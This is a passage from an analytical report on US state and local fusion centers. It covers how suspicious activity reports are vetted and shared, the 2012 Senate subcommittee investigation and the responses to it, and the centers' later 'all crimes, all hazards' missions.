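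The absence of classified files is only partly reassuring. HSIN was supporting security for the football World Cup while the intruders had access, and *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network* (Warner, 2026) called its contents "highly sensitive". All six fusion centers in GAO's 2023 audit considered the network an effective tool. In October, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that GAO would examine the breach and would probably criticise DHS for telling Congress late.

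### What one more reader adds

Each added reader raises both the chance that someone will connect the facts and the chance that the facts will leak. The risk of a leak is easy to underestimate because each person adds so little to it. If each of *n* readers independently has a probability *p* of leaking a file in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, a number made up for illustration, the chance is about 1% for 1,000 readers and more than 99% for 500,000.

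The benefit does not grow in the same way, because some readers are far more likely than others to recognize what a report means. The New York agents on the Cole case would have seen more significance in Mihdhar's visa than thousands of randomly chosen officials. If an agency shares a report with the most relevant readers first, it gets much of the benefit early, while later readers keep adding to the risk. But nobody can reliably identify those readers in advance, which was the original argument against "need to know". Adding readers also does not guarantee that anyone will act, since 50 to 60 people read the CIA's cables about Mihdhar without getting his name to the right place.

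Narrower access lowers *n* for each file. With a catalogue, an unexpected reader can still discover that a report exists, but this helps only if someone answers requests quickly. Auditing lowers *p*, since people who expect to be caught are less likely to copy files. It can also stop a leaker after a hundred files instead of a hundred thousand. Neither measure does much to prevent a BlueLeaks-style intrusion through a supplier. That risk depends on how many organizations keep their files in one place and how well the supplier separates each organization's files.

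Auditing also depends on what people do with the results. Supervisors of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, had seen him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. They told him to stop but did not give security officials the full details. On HSIN in 2026, alarms went off but analysts explained them away, and the intruders then deleted records that would have helped show what they had taken.

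Stricter monitoring could also discourage useful curiosity. In August 2001, an FBI analyst found the cable about Hazmi's flight while going through old CIA files in her free time. Software that detects unusual access might flag someone like her, so a supervisor should ask what the person is looking for before cutting off their account.

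## How state and local fusion centers turn tips into intelligence reports

Clearances and tear lines help federal secrets reach local police. But police officers, security guards and residents notice things that no federal analyst will see, such as a stranger photographing the cameras at a chemical plant. Until about 2008, reports of such things mostly stayed with the police department that took them, or went to the FBI by phone, fax or email. State and local fusion centers are supposed to pass information both ways between federal agencies and local police.

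### Who owns and pays for the centers

States and cities opened the first centers on their own initiative. The Congressional Research Service traced the idea partly to intelligence-led policing, in which commanders use analysis to decide where to send officers. It also pointed to an older federal programme that pools intelligence on drug trafficking, and to support from governors and their homeland security advisers. The centers always covered crime as well as terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2007) defined a fusion center as a joint effort to deal with "criminal and terrorist activity".

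The August 2007 law created a federal programme to support fusion centers. One of its provisions, the U.S. Code's *Information sharing incentives*, lets agency heads consider how well employees share information when awarding cash bonuses, a modest version of the reward the 9/11 Commission had wanted. The next provision requires the Department of Homeland Security to assign officers and analysts to the centers as far as practicable. These officers help local agencies use federal information, review what those agencies collect, write reports based on it and help distribute them. The department also sets guidelines on matters such as privacy and measuring performance. But each center still belongs to its state, which can refuse federal officers.

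Congress authorized only $10 million a year for this programme from 2008 to 2012. Much more federal money comes through general homeland security grants to states and cities. Those grants helped to establish the Kansas City center and still sustain it, according to a deputy chief of the city's police (Mabin (2026), in *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*). They also give the federal government some influence over centers it does not own. For example, FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used its grant guidance for 2012 to set out the basic capabilities a center should have, including handling suspicious activity reports and passing on alerts.

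Under this arrangement, a center can't count on the money. Three inspectors general examined the network in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (2017). According to their summary, reposted by The Black Vault, unpredictable federal support had left centers "focused on sustaining operations rather than enhancing capabilities". The problem has continued. In July 2026 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that the administration had paused, cancelled or politicized almost $1 billion in security and public safety grants, though not all of that money was for fusion centers.

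In a February 2026 statement to a House committee, published with Mabin's, Mike Sena reported that there were 80 centers, with more than 3,200 people working in or with them. Sena heads the centers' national association and runs the San Francisco Bay Area center. His association depends on federal support, so he had an interest in presenting the centers well, but he also gave the committee a long list of their problems.

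### How they differ from the FBI's task forces

The FBI runs Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which operated in 103 cities in 2013, to investigate particular cases. A local detective on a task force works under the FBI, interviewing witnesses and following suspects. State and local governments generally run fusion centers, where analysts decide whether a tip is worth passing on, look for patterns across many tips, and write bulletins.

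The division is less clear in practice. GAO visited seven centers for *Information Sharing*, its 2013 audit of the reporting system. Officials at three of them said they might do some investigating before passing on a tip, and one explained that this helped the center judge whether the tip was worth sharing. FBI officials worried that a center might disrupt an investigation it didn't know about, or wrongly dismiss a tip the bureau needed.

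### From a tip to a federal report

A suspicious activity report begins when someone sees something odd and a police officer writes it down. One report described a man named Tariq Razak as "meticulously" studying the entrances and exits of a train station.

The officer's own department reviews the report first, and then an analyst at the fusion center vets it against a national standard. According to the Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Privacy Fact Sheet* (2012), the analyst must consider all the available facts and decide whether there is a potential link to terrorism. If the analyst finds one, the report goes into eGuardian, an unclassified FBI system that other centers and police departments can search. Copies go to the FBI's classified system and to the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office. A task force then assesses the report and may open an investigation. In Razak's case,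 the FBI questioned him.

A Homeland Security officer at the center can also use local information to write a separate federal intelligence report, which need not concern terrorism. For example, it might describe a new way of hiding drugs in a truck, which would interest border officers in other states. The officer sends a draft to headquarters, where reviewers decide whether to release it to other federal agencies. A Senate subcommittee found serious faults in many of these reports.

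Federal officials could not order the centers to use eGuardian. At first many centers preferred a rival system, Shared Spaces, which let them keep reports on their own servers and delete them when state privacy rules required it. In November 2011 the Justice Department believed about 1,000 terrorism-related reports were in Shared Spaces but not in eGuardian. A year later the FBI still could not confirm that it had received 200 to 300 of them. The department had planned to stop centers from withholding reports from eGuardian, but the official in charge told GAO he could not compel them because they owned the servers.

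The FBI then changed eGuardian to meet some of the privacy concerns, and eGuardian became the only national platform in January 2014. Making these changes was slower than giving an order, but it addressed the centers' reasons for holding back. Legal restrictions in their states had kept two centers from joining the national reporting system as of 2013.

### The standard for sharing a report

The national standard, which dates from 2008 and was revised in 2009 and 2015, defines suspicious activity as "observed behavior reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning associated with terrorism or other criminal ...". According to training slides from Crime Stoppers USA (2018), the other criminal activity must also be connected to terrorism.

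To apply the standard, an analyst must check that the behaviour fits at least one of 16 categories and then judge from the context whether it might be linked to terrorism. Seven of the categories describe mostly criminal acts, such as breaking into a restricted site or attacking a computer network. The other nine include things people may lawfully do, such as taking photographs, watching a building through binoculars or learning about security. For these, the 2009 version required specific facts suggesting that the behaviour was not innocent. It also said that race, ethnicity, national origin and religion should not be grounds for suspicion.

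A suspicious activity report can circulate nationally without meeting the legal standard for police intelligence databases. Under a federal regulation known as Part 23, those databases can hold criminal intelligence about a person only if there is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is involved in a crime.

Razak and four other US citizens, none of them charged with a crime, challenged the standard in court. The report on Wiley Gill, one of the five, recorded that he had converted to Islam, seemed pious and might have a computer game resembling a flight simulator. FBI agents visited his sister and asked her about his faith. The analyst who passed this report appears not to have followed the rule on religion.

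A federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wiley Gill v. DOJ* (Smith, 2019). The court accepted that some reports, including those on the plaintiffs, did not reach reasonable suspicion, but it held that the government could reasonably treat tips differently from the criminal intelligence that Part 23 covers. It also held that the government had not needed to consult the public before issuing the standard, partly because analysts kept so much discretion in applying it. The court did not decide whether the standard was constitutional because the plaintiffs had not raised the question.

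The practical case for the lower threshold is that a tip may look harmless until another arrives from a different city. If police could share only reports that already justified suspicion of a crime, they might never connect the two. But wrong tips harm people like Gill and Razak, and officials' idea of what looks suspicious can change. Patel (2026) argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that a presidential order has turned this federal and local system against the administration's political opponents.

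The FBI complained that the standard excluded too much, since its 16 behaviours left out subjects the FBI investigates, such as terrorist financing. One center sent its local task force about 270 potentially terrorism-related reports between June 2011 and October 2012. Only about 10% met the standard, but FBI officials wanted the others too. Of the seven centers GAO visited, three said they always or usually sent reports that didn't meet the standard, three said they sent some, and one said it never did because of its privacy policy.

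### Counting reports but not results

GAO found that the number of terrorism-related reports available to the system's users rose from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. The FBI opened 1,287 investigations based on such reports in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, or about one for every 22 reports in the system by October 2012. None of the task force officials GAO interviewed thought that the system had overwhelmed them with irrelevant information.

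But the FBI did not systematically track how many of the reports led to arrests or convictions, or helped stop a plot. An investigation shows only that a report seemed worth pursuing. Homeland Security had used another measure, judging 69% of a sample of 3,044 reports useful or potentially useful for analysis. To qualify, a report had to meet the national standard and contain details such as a name, an address or a full description of the incident, so a well-written account of an innocent man photographing a bridge could qualify.

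Executives at all seven centers and officials at all five police departments GAO interviewed also said it was important to hear what happened to the reports they sent. Officers who never hear back cannot learn which details helped, and may stop reporting. The FBI posted its initial assessments in eGuardian, but staff at four of the seven centers did not know that.

GAO made five recommendations, and the Justice Department agreed with all of them. The government carried out four, including better feedback and surveys of the officers who had taken the training. It did not develop a way to measure results, so ten years after the reporting programme began, nobody could say how often it had helped to prevent an attack. FBI officials said in August 2017 that linking reports to outcomes would mean going through cases by hand in several computer systems, and that automating the work was not a priority.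 GAO's web page for *Information Sharing* now lists that recommendation as closed and "not implemented".

### Passing warnings down

Federal warnings reach the centers through the Homeland Security Information Network and through a separate network for material classified up to Secret. DHS's archived page *National Network of Fusion Centers* says the department had installed the Secret network at more than 60 centers and sent over 90 of its staff into the field. ASDWA's *State and Local Fusion Centers* (2010), a notice from the association of state drinking-water officials to its members, says center staff can use that network to read current terrorism reporting from the NCTC.

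The center then has to work out what a warning means locally. Suppose a federal bulletin says a terrorist group is urging its followers to steal chlorine. Police need to know what a stolen cylinder looks like in the back of a van. A water utility that uses chlorine needs to check its stock and its locks, and a hospital needs to know how to treat people who have breathed the gas. The bulletin's author in Washington is unlikely to know which sites in a county store chlorine, but someone at the center can find out.

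Sena described one case to the House committee. On the night before the Super Bowl in February 2026, federal officials briefed his center on threats to sabotage passenger trains in Italy, which was hosting the Winter Olympics. Local, state and federal analysts identified the methods involved and wrote a bulletin for front-line staff around the Bay Area. He had unusual help, because Homeland Security's intelligence office had sent him 14 people for the Super Bowl. CBS News reported that in 2025 the office had faced a plan for deep staff cuts, which police groups opposed.

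Fusion centers also share information with each other. Days before the same game, the center in Sacramento found online posts by a man who planned to fly a drone over the stadium. He had already been convicted of doing so in 2017. The Sacramento center alerted Sena's center, and police seized the drone.

According to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted by FAS, many fusion center officials in the network's early years said they got plenty of federal information but never seemed to get the "right information". Sena made similar complaints in 2026, saying that tips still arrived by many routes with no reliable way to bring them together, that analysts had to enter the same data into several systems, and that centers often lacked timely information on cyber threats.

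### Why most tips are false alarms

Even a good filter will pass mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any center's performance.

Suppose fusion centers receive 100,000 tips, 10 of which concern real plots. Even if analysts pass on 90% of the real tips and only 1% of the false ones, investigators will receive 9 real tips and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 0.9% of the tips they receive will concern real plots.

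A second source can make it much more likely that a tip is real. Suppose such a source turns up for 50% of real tips and 1% of false ones, making it 50 times more likely to appear when the plot is real. Before it appeared, the odds that the tip was real were 9 to 1,000. Multiplying them by 50 gives 450 to 1,000, or a probability of about 31%.

| Tips | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
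| All tips | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Passed by analysts | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Passed, with an independent second source | 4.5 on average | about 10 | 31% |
| Passed, with a second record that repeats the first | 4.5 on average | about 500 | 0.9% |

If 31% of tips concern real plots, it makes sense to assign investigators to every tip. At 0.9%, a quick check may still be worthwhile because an attack could kill many people, but about 99 out of 100 checks will concern someone who has done nothing wrong. In this example, half the real plots that got past the analysts have no second source, so they remain among nearly 1,000 weaker-looking tips.

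The last row shows the probability when the second source is not independent. A security guard might tell a police officer about a man with a camera and then call an FBI tip line, creating two records that both depend on what the guard saw. If false tips get repeated as often as real ones, the second record doesn't help distinguish them, and the probability stays at 0.9%. An analyst who mistakes the repeat for confirmation will overestimate the probability that the case is real by a factor of more than 30.

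This can easily happen. Private guards near Boston stopped James Prigoff, a professional photographer and another plaintiff in the Gill case, from photographing a work of public art. The incident produced several suspicious activity reports. Each report would need to record who originally saw what, and later reports would have to keep that information, so that the incident isn't counted more than once.

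A case in Seattle shows how an independent source can make a tip more credible. In July 2011 two Marines reported that a driver had looked at the government licence plate on their vehicle and then tried to run them off the road. Their report reached the state fusion center and the local FBI task force. A separate FBI investigation had already found that the driver had recently been in contact with a man charged over a plot to attack a military site in the city. Because that information did not come from the Marines, it was a good reason to take their report more seriously. By September the driver had been arrested for assaulting them.

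## The 2012 Senate investigation and the replies to it

On 3 October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* after a two-year investigation by its staff. GAO's audits mostly counted reports and asked officials about them, but the subcommittee's staff read the reports. They concluded that the centers' intelligence was often late, poorly written and unrelated to terrorism.

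Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, launched the inquiry. Carl Levin, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, also signed the report. The subcommittee is part of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, two of whose leaders, Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, had sponsored the 2007 law that gave federal support for the centers a legal basis.

### What the investigators examined

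The staff concentrated on reports written from local information by Homeland Security officers stationed at the centers. The department called these Homeland Intelligence Reports at the time. The staff collected 610 drafts that officers filed between 1 April 2009 and 30 April 2010. They also reviewed more than 80,000 pages of other documents, surveyed the centers and interviewed over 50 current and former officials and outside experts.

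The Senate investigators checked whether headquarters had published or cancelled each draft report, and read the reviewers' comments on the cancelled ones. For the published reports, they asked whether the contents had any connection to terrorism, how long the department had taken to send them out, and whether other agencies could already have learned the same thing from the FBI or the news. They did not score each report for usefulness.

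| What the investigators counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 610 |
| Drafts that headquarters cancelled | 188 (31%) |
| Unclassified reports that headquarters published | 386 |
| Published unclassified reports with some link to terrorism | 94 (24%) |
| Terrorism-related reports that appeared to duplicate a faster FBI channel | More than a quarter of the 94 |
| Time from receipt to publication | Months, for most of the 94 |

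The network had about 70 centers at the time, so it produced little more than one unclassified terrorism-related report per center in 13 months. Most of the other published reports described arrests for smuggling drugs, cash or people. The staff found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

Much of the overlap with the FBI came from encounters with people on the terrorist watchlist. When a police officer stops someone on the list, the officer can call the FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center, which alerts the agencies concerned. A Homeland Security officer who wrote up the same traffic stop for headquarters was therefore often repeating information that had already been shared. Other reports repeated press releases or newspaper articles.

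The cancelled drafts were often worse. One officer reported two men in a bass boat near the Mexican border because, among other things, they had avoided eye contact and were fishing in windy weather. Another wrote up a leaflet in which the Mongols, a California motorcycle club, advised members to be polite if the police stopped them. A third reported a Muslim community group's reading list because some of the books' authors had records in TIDE, the NCTC's terrorist database. A reviewer objected that the department could not report on books just because they were on a list. Officers also filed drafts on American citizens who had spoken at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting, according to Security Magazine's *Senate report investigates costly DHS fusion centers*.

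Headquarters did stop these drafts. In 2009 the department had begun having its lawyers, privacy office and civil liberties office review every draft, as well as its intelligence staff. This kept most of the troubling material from leaving the department but added months to the process. The department also kept copies of cancelled drafts about Americans, and the investigators thought this might violate the Privacy Act.

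The study had no comparison group, because the staff did not apply the same tests to FBI or CIA reports. Raw intelligence from any agency includes a lot that nobody uses, so a cancellation rate of 31% might be poor or fairly ordinary for new offices with a strict review. The investigators had stronger evidence about the content of particular drafts, since no comparison is needed to see that a reading list is not a threat report. They also had testimony from people who had handled the material, including a former senior reports officer who estimated that 85% of the reports from the centers were of no benefit to anyone.

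### Why the reports were poor

The department gave its officers five days or less of training before sending them to write intelligence reports, largely about Americans. That is little time to learn both what makes a report useful to an analyst in another agency and which activities the Constitution protects.

Managers then judged the officers partly by how many reports they filed. An officer who had heard nothing about terrorism all month therefore had a reason to write up something like the bass boat rather than file nothing and look idle. Reviewers at headquarters were supposed to catch weak drafts, but supervisors sometimes overruled them when they wanted to cancel one. Officers who repeatedly broke the department's guidelines faced no sanction.

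The 9/11 Commission wanted to reward officials for sharing information, and at the fusion centers the department did this by counting the reports they wrote. The number of reports rose, but officers faced no penalty for writing reports that weren't worth reading.

### Missing money and missing assessments

Homeland Security could not tell the investigators how much it had spent on the centers. Its estimates for 2003 to 2011 ran from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Most of the money went from FEMA to the states as general security grants, and the states passed it on to cities and agencies. FEMA did not require them to record how much reached each center.

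Some of what the states bought had little to do with analysis. San Diego's center spent nearly $75,000 on 55 flat-screen televisions. Officials there said the televisions were for "open-source monitoring" and, when asked, told investigators this meant watching the news. In Cleveland, fusion center grant money bought rugged laptops that went to the county medical examiner.

The department knew about many of the centers' weaknesses. In 2010, at its request, the office of the program manager for the Information Sharing Environment assessed the centers and found widespread gaps in their basic ability to share counterterrorism information. Department leaders continued to praise the centers to Congress without mentioning the findings. When the subcommittee asked for the assessment, officials first denied that it existed, then disputed whether Congress could see it, then handed it over. Department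 officials also counted centers in Wyoming and Philadelphia as part of the network when neither was operating.

The investigators blamed Congress as well as the department. FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) quotes them as writing that "amid all the congressional oversight" some of the worst problems had gone largely unexamined. Congressional committees had held hearings on the centers for years but relied heavily on what the department chose to tell them.

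### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district, a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman who looked through the computer logs found that somebody had connected to the control system from an internet address in Russia five months earlier. The utility reported this, and the information reached the state's fusion center.

On 10 November the center reported that an intruder had stolen login details from the company that supplied the control software, entered the system from Russia and burned out the pump by switching it on and off. Homeland Security's intelligence office soon issued a similar report and presented the allegations as fact in a daily briefing sent to Congress and the intelligence community. A security consultant then made the center's report public, and newspapers described what would have been the first known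 foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

None of this had happened. The person who connected from Russia was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He was there on a family holiday in June when the utility asked him to look at some data, and the log showed his username beside the Russian IP address. Nobody from the fusion center had called him. He spoke to the FBI after the news broke, and by 22 November it and the department's cybersecurity specialists had found no evidence of an intrusion. The Senate investigators observed that almost nothing in the original report was correct except that the pump had broken.

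The department's intelligence office did not retract its report even then. Officials told the subcommittee that such reports are meant to generate interest and that this one had.

A report written from a first, unchecked account will sometimes be wrong, and officials would have been criticised for withholding a warning of a real attack. But a call to the man named in the log would have taken minutes. The errors also became more persuasive as they spread, because a state report, a federal report and a briefing to Congress looked like three sources although all relied on one reading of one log. By then the government had specialists who could check the claim, and they checked it within days and found it false, but the intelligence office had no routine for telling its readers.

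Delay had been the main problem with the reports in the 2009–10 sample, but speed made the water pump case worse. An order to publish faster would have helped with the reports on watchlist encounters but not with the one on the water pump.

### The Tucson shooting

On 8 January 2011 Jared Loughner opened fire at a public meeting in Tucson, Arizona, killing six people and wounding Representative Gabrielle Giffords and a dozen others. While police were still trying to learn his motive, Arizona's fusion center circulated a document that linked him to American Renaissance, a white nationalist publication, and described the publication as an anti-government and antisemitic group.

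The document leaked, and Fox News reported the supposed link the next day, attributing the information to the Department of Homeland Security. The department had not established a link. American Renaissance's editor, Jared Taylor, said he had no record of contact with Loughner and disputed the description of his organization. Investigators never found that the publication played a part in the attack.

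The center was trying to help, since police elsewhere needed to know whether Loughner had accomplices. But officers who believed the document might have looked for accomplices among the wrong people. After the leak, the public also mistook a state office's guess for a federal finding. Readers outside the government could not easily tell a center's work from the department's, and the department had to answer for a document it had not written.

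### The claimed successes

The investigators also checked four cases that Homeland Security had promoted as successes. One involved Najibullah Zazi, an al-Qaeda recruit living in Colorado whom the FBI arrested in September 2009 over a plan to bomb the New York subway. Analysts from Colorado's fusion center had helped the FBI after its investigation began.

For each case, the staff asked whether the center's contribution was as significant as the department had claimed, whether it was the kind of intelligence work expected of a fusion center, and whether it would have happened without one. They could not confirm that the cases met these tests. The last test is hard to pass. If a state police analyst at the Colorado center looked up records for the FBI, they could probably have done the same from state police headquarters, though perhaps less quickly. The staff's finding is therefore a criticism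 of the department's claims more than of the people who helped.

### What the subcommittee recommended

The government adopted few of the recommendations as the subcommittee had written them.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Congress should clarify why the federal government supports the centers and revisit the law | Congress left the law's broad definition in place, which covers crime as well as terrorism |
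| Homeland Security should stop duplicating other agencies' reporting | Suspicious activity reports moved to a single national platform in 2014, but the department's officers kept writing separate intelligence reports |
| It should train and certify the officers who write reports | Collins listed training among the needs that remained in October 2012 |
| It should restrict grants to items that help a center's counterterrorism work | FEMA tied grants to a set of basic capabilities, which also serve ordinary police work |
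| It should track how much money each center receives | The department began collecting the centers' spending figures, but in 2014 GAO still found its accounting for grants inaccurate |
| The program manager for the Information Sharing Environment should evaluate the centers | Homeland Security ran the annual assessments itself, and the manager's post fell vacant in 2017 |
| Funding should depend on each center's value and performance | Centers had to take part in the assessment to use the grants, but a high score did not earn more money |
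| The department should tell Congress promptly about serious problems | GAO was again likely to fault it for late notice after the 2026 breach of its information network |
| It should stop keeping improper reports on Americans and remove officers who write them | Disputes over what its officers collect continued after 2012 |

Some of these changes began before the report appeared. FEMA had set out the basic capabilities in its 2012 grant guidance, and the department had started annual assessments in 2011. The Senate investigation may have sped up these changes but did not cause them.

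### The committee's defence

Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, rejected the report within hours. In a statement quoted by Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012), he said the report's examples did not support its "core assertion" that the centers had been unable to contribute meaningfully to federal counterterrorism. He said the centers had played a significant role in many recent cases and had helped generate hundreds of tips that led to FBI investigations then under way. He accepted that some centers might have misused grant money.

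This became known as the committee's reply, but Senator Collins, the committee's senior Republican, was much less hostile to the report. She called it "an important contribution" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report*. She wanted more transparent budgets, better measures of performance and proper training for analysts, which is close to what the subcommittee had asked for.

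Lieberman had a good point about the tips. The 610 drafts were only one type of product from the centers, and federal employees wrote them. The centers sent suspicious activity reports to the FBI by a separate route, so any investigations those reports led to would not show up in the sample. The investigators therefore had strong evidence about the department's reporting officers but much weaker evidence about the centers as a whole.

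The number of investigations is weak evidence that the centers were effective, because the FBI did not track the results. The centers could have generated a large number by finding real plotters or by sending agents to question photographers.

Civil liberties groups thought he had answered the wrong complaint. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, Dansky (2012) said that the subcommittee had criticised the department for failing to ensure proper oversight of the centers. A center that had helped in a terrorism case could still have been keeping files on people's reading lists.

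### Homeland Security and the police

Homeland Security called the findings outdated and inaccurate. The newest draft in the sample was 29 months old when the Senate report came out, and the department had since changed its review process and some of its training. Readers therefore could not use the sample to judge the intelligence reports being written in late 2012. However, the department was partly responsible for the delay, since it had withheld documents and resisted the subcommittee's requests. It also offered no comparable sample of newer reports to show that they were better.

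The department's second and stronger objection, according to Security Magazine, was that the investigators had looked too much at what the centers produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. Centers also pass warnings from Washington to the police, utilities and hospitals that need them. The investigators did not test whether a sheriff had received a useful bulletin or knew whom to call about it. A study of reports sent to headquarters would miss the centers' most valuable work if that work was helping local agencies in these ways.

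Police and sheriffs' associations and the centers' own national association argued that the subcommittee had misunderstood whom the centers work for. States and cities own the centers, and a police chief may value one because it helped find a murder suspect. The associations were not neutral, since their members ran many of the centers and received the grants, but their members also used the centers. Their satisfaction is reasonable evidence that the centers helped local police, but it does not show whether the counterterrorism results justified the federal spending.

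### Were the centers the right place to look for terrorists?

The subcommittee judged the centers by their contribution to federal counterterrorism. emptywheel's critical blog post *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012) reduced the subcommittee's reasoning to the claim that the centers had failed because they "have not found any terrorists".

One objection to the Senate's findings is that the centers had few terrorists to find. Lincoln Daily News (2012) described how state officials soon realized that they had little local intelligence about terrorism, while their police dealt with drugs, guns and violence every day. The centers began to handle ordinary crime reports, which the 2007 law allowed. Most states will go years without a terrorist plot, so a center there could do everything right and still have no counterterrorism results to show the Senate.

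The 13 months of the sample did, however, include the killing of a soldier outside a recruiting office in Little Rock, Arkansas, Zazi's plot, the Fort Hood shooting and the attempt to bomb Flight 253. The sample ended the day before Faisal Shahzad tried to bomb Times Square. The centers' federal reports gave no warning of any of these, and a lack of plots can't explain that. But with so few plots, this is thin evidence about how often a center would catch one, particularly because Abdulmutallab and al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch prepared the attack on the flight in Yemen, where no American police officer would have noticed it.

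The test was also fair to the department in one respect. Officials had used counterterrorism to justify the spending, so lawmakers were entitled to ask whether they had got what they were told they were buying. It would be unfair to judge everything a center does by that test, and Coburn came close to doing so in public. He told NPR that the centers had not produced "one piece of actionable intelligence in nine years" and had cost "probably in excess of $1.4 billion" (Johnson, 2012). But his staff had sampled only 13 months of one kind of report, and $1.4 billion was the top of the department's range.

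### The House review of 2013

Peter King, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, also disputed the Senate's findings. In the committee's *Chairman King Statement on Fusion Center Report from Senate Subcommittee*, he welcomed scrutiny of the centers in principle but thought the subcommittee had generalised too broadly. He told FCW that it had failed to acknowledge many of the centers' contributions, and that his committee would publish an extensive review "in the coming weeks".

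The review came out nine months later, on 26 July 2013. Michael McCaul, who by then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, and King presented it in the committee's *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013). The Republican majority's staff had studied centers across the country and treated the network as a national asset that needed improvement. They did not read a fixed set of intelligence reports, as the Senate investigators had, so they could not show that the Senate's account of those reports was wrong.

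The House Homeland Security Committee staff's findings were less of a rebuttal than King's first statement had suggested. The staff found that the centers were not working together as well as they should, and that a number of problems kept the network from reaching its potential. They wanted a national strategy for the centers, closer involvement by the FBI and better ways to measure what the centers achieved. The centers' association and its partners published such a strategy in 2014. McCaul ordered another staff review in 2017, which the committee described as building on the first.

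The two chambers disagreed about whether the centers were worth having, but both wanted better evidence of what the centers achieved. The House staff wanted the evidence to help improve the network, while the Senate staff wanted funding to depend on it.

### What later assessments measured

GAO had asked for such evidence before either study. In 2010 it recommended that Homeland Security define the steps and set a target date for developing a standard set of measures of the centers' results and value. The department agreed, and reported on its progress in October 2013.

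DHS's main tool was an annual assessment. The *2013 Fusion Center Assessment* covered all 78 centers then in the network and was part of a wider programme meant to give "an objective basis to demonstrate the value of fusion centers". Each center answered questions about its capabilities, and the department checked the answers and calculated a score out of 100. The average score rose from about 77 in 2011 to about 92 in 2013.

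Centers earned most of their points for having things in place, such as an approved plan for receiving federal threat information, a privacy policy, or analysts who had completed their training. The first assessment, in 2010, found that many centers lacked these, and closing the gaps was worthwhile. A center with a privacy policy and trained analysts is less likely to file a report on a reading list. But the Senate had complained about the quality of the intelligence, and a center could raise its score without improving its reports.

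The department added some measures that came closer to results. It surveyed recipients of the centers' products and counted the suspicious activity reports that led the FBI to open an investigation or helped with an existing one. These measures can show whether a center's customers find its work useful, but not how often the work prevented an attack. Neither the department nor GAO has published a repeat of the Senate's sample, which would show whether fewer reports now duplicate the FBI's or arrive months late.

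GAO examined the assessments in November 2014 and credited the department with measuring capabilities and starting to measure results. It found much the same problem with tracking money as the Senate had. States classified their grant projects inconsistently, so FEMA's figures did not reliably show how much had gone to the centers.

It is still unclear who is responsible for the network. The Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the centers, writes that no federal body accepts responsibility for overseeing them. Homeland Security can score a center and set conditions on its grants, but the center's director answers to a state or a city. If a center's analyst sends out another report like the one about the water pump, the department can ask for a correction but cannot discipline the analyst.

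## Fusion centers after 2012, wider missions and the warning before January 6

The Senate investigators judged the centers as counterterrorism offices, but by 2012 most had taken on a much wider mission, usually called "all crimes, all hazards". It covers gangs, drugs and robbery as well as terrorism, along with dangers that may involve no crime, such as hurricanes and disease outbreaks. The change made the centers more useful to the police who ran them, but it is harder to say whether it made them better at warning. The best-documented test is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, because Washington's own fusion center, which had this broad mission, saw the danger about two weeks ahead.

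### Why the mission widened

The centers' origins, as well as the rarity of local terrorism, drew them towards ordinary crime. In the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Mike Sena* (2022), Sena, the head of the centers' association, said that agencies built each center around local requirements. Most grew out of existing criminal intelligence units, and a handful out of emergency management agencies. A center that began as a drug intelligence unit already had cases to work on.

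Federal money probably encouraged fusion centers to widen their missions. FEMA's grant conditions and the annual assessments concerned general capabilities, which a center could demonstrate with burglary cases as easily as with bomb plots. A center that handled many kinds of cases also had more work to show its funders than one that handled only terrorism. But the grants did not always support a wider mission. Sena said that FEMA's grant staff had turned down training on domestic terrorism because it lacked a link to international terrorism, and that a separate Justice Department programme that taught police about domestic terrorism lost funding in 2017.

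The argument for a wider mission is that analysts who handle other threats every week keep up their skills and contacts, so they know whom to call when a threat concerns terrorism. In 2018 social media companies were flooding the FBI's San Francisco office with reports of threats to people's lives, and nobody had a good way to sort them. Sena's center taught the companies to send it the most serious ones as suspicious activity reports. Some companies told him they had been spending four hours finding the right police force, which his analysts could often do in minutes. In one case the analysts helped identify a child who was planning a mass attack, and state police in West Virginia took away his gun.

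Local police also have broader powers to investigate crime than any single federal agency, so they may notice a plot when the only crime so far is a theft or an assault. A center that looked only at terrorism would miss those early signs.

One argument against broad missions is that they spread a small staff thinly. Sena's center had about 85 people, but he said others had as few as four. Four people who cover drugs, gangs, hacking and storms can't also know the members and habits of every violent group in the country.

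A broader mission also weakens the limits on whom a center may watch. An analyst with a counterterrorism mission can refuse to look into a protest group because it has no link to terrorism. Under an "all hazards" mission, a march that might block a road is arguably the center's business. Sena answered that training and written privacy policies can protect people's rights, and every center must have such a policy. But a policy restrains an analyst only if a supervisor enforces it, and the supervisor may be the person who asked for the report.

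### What Washington's fusion center saw

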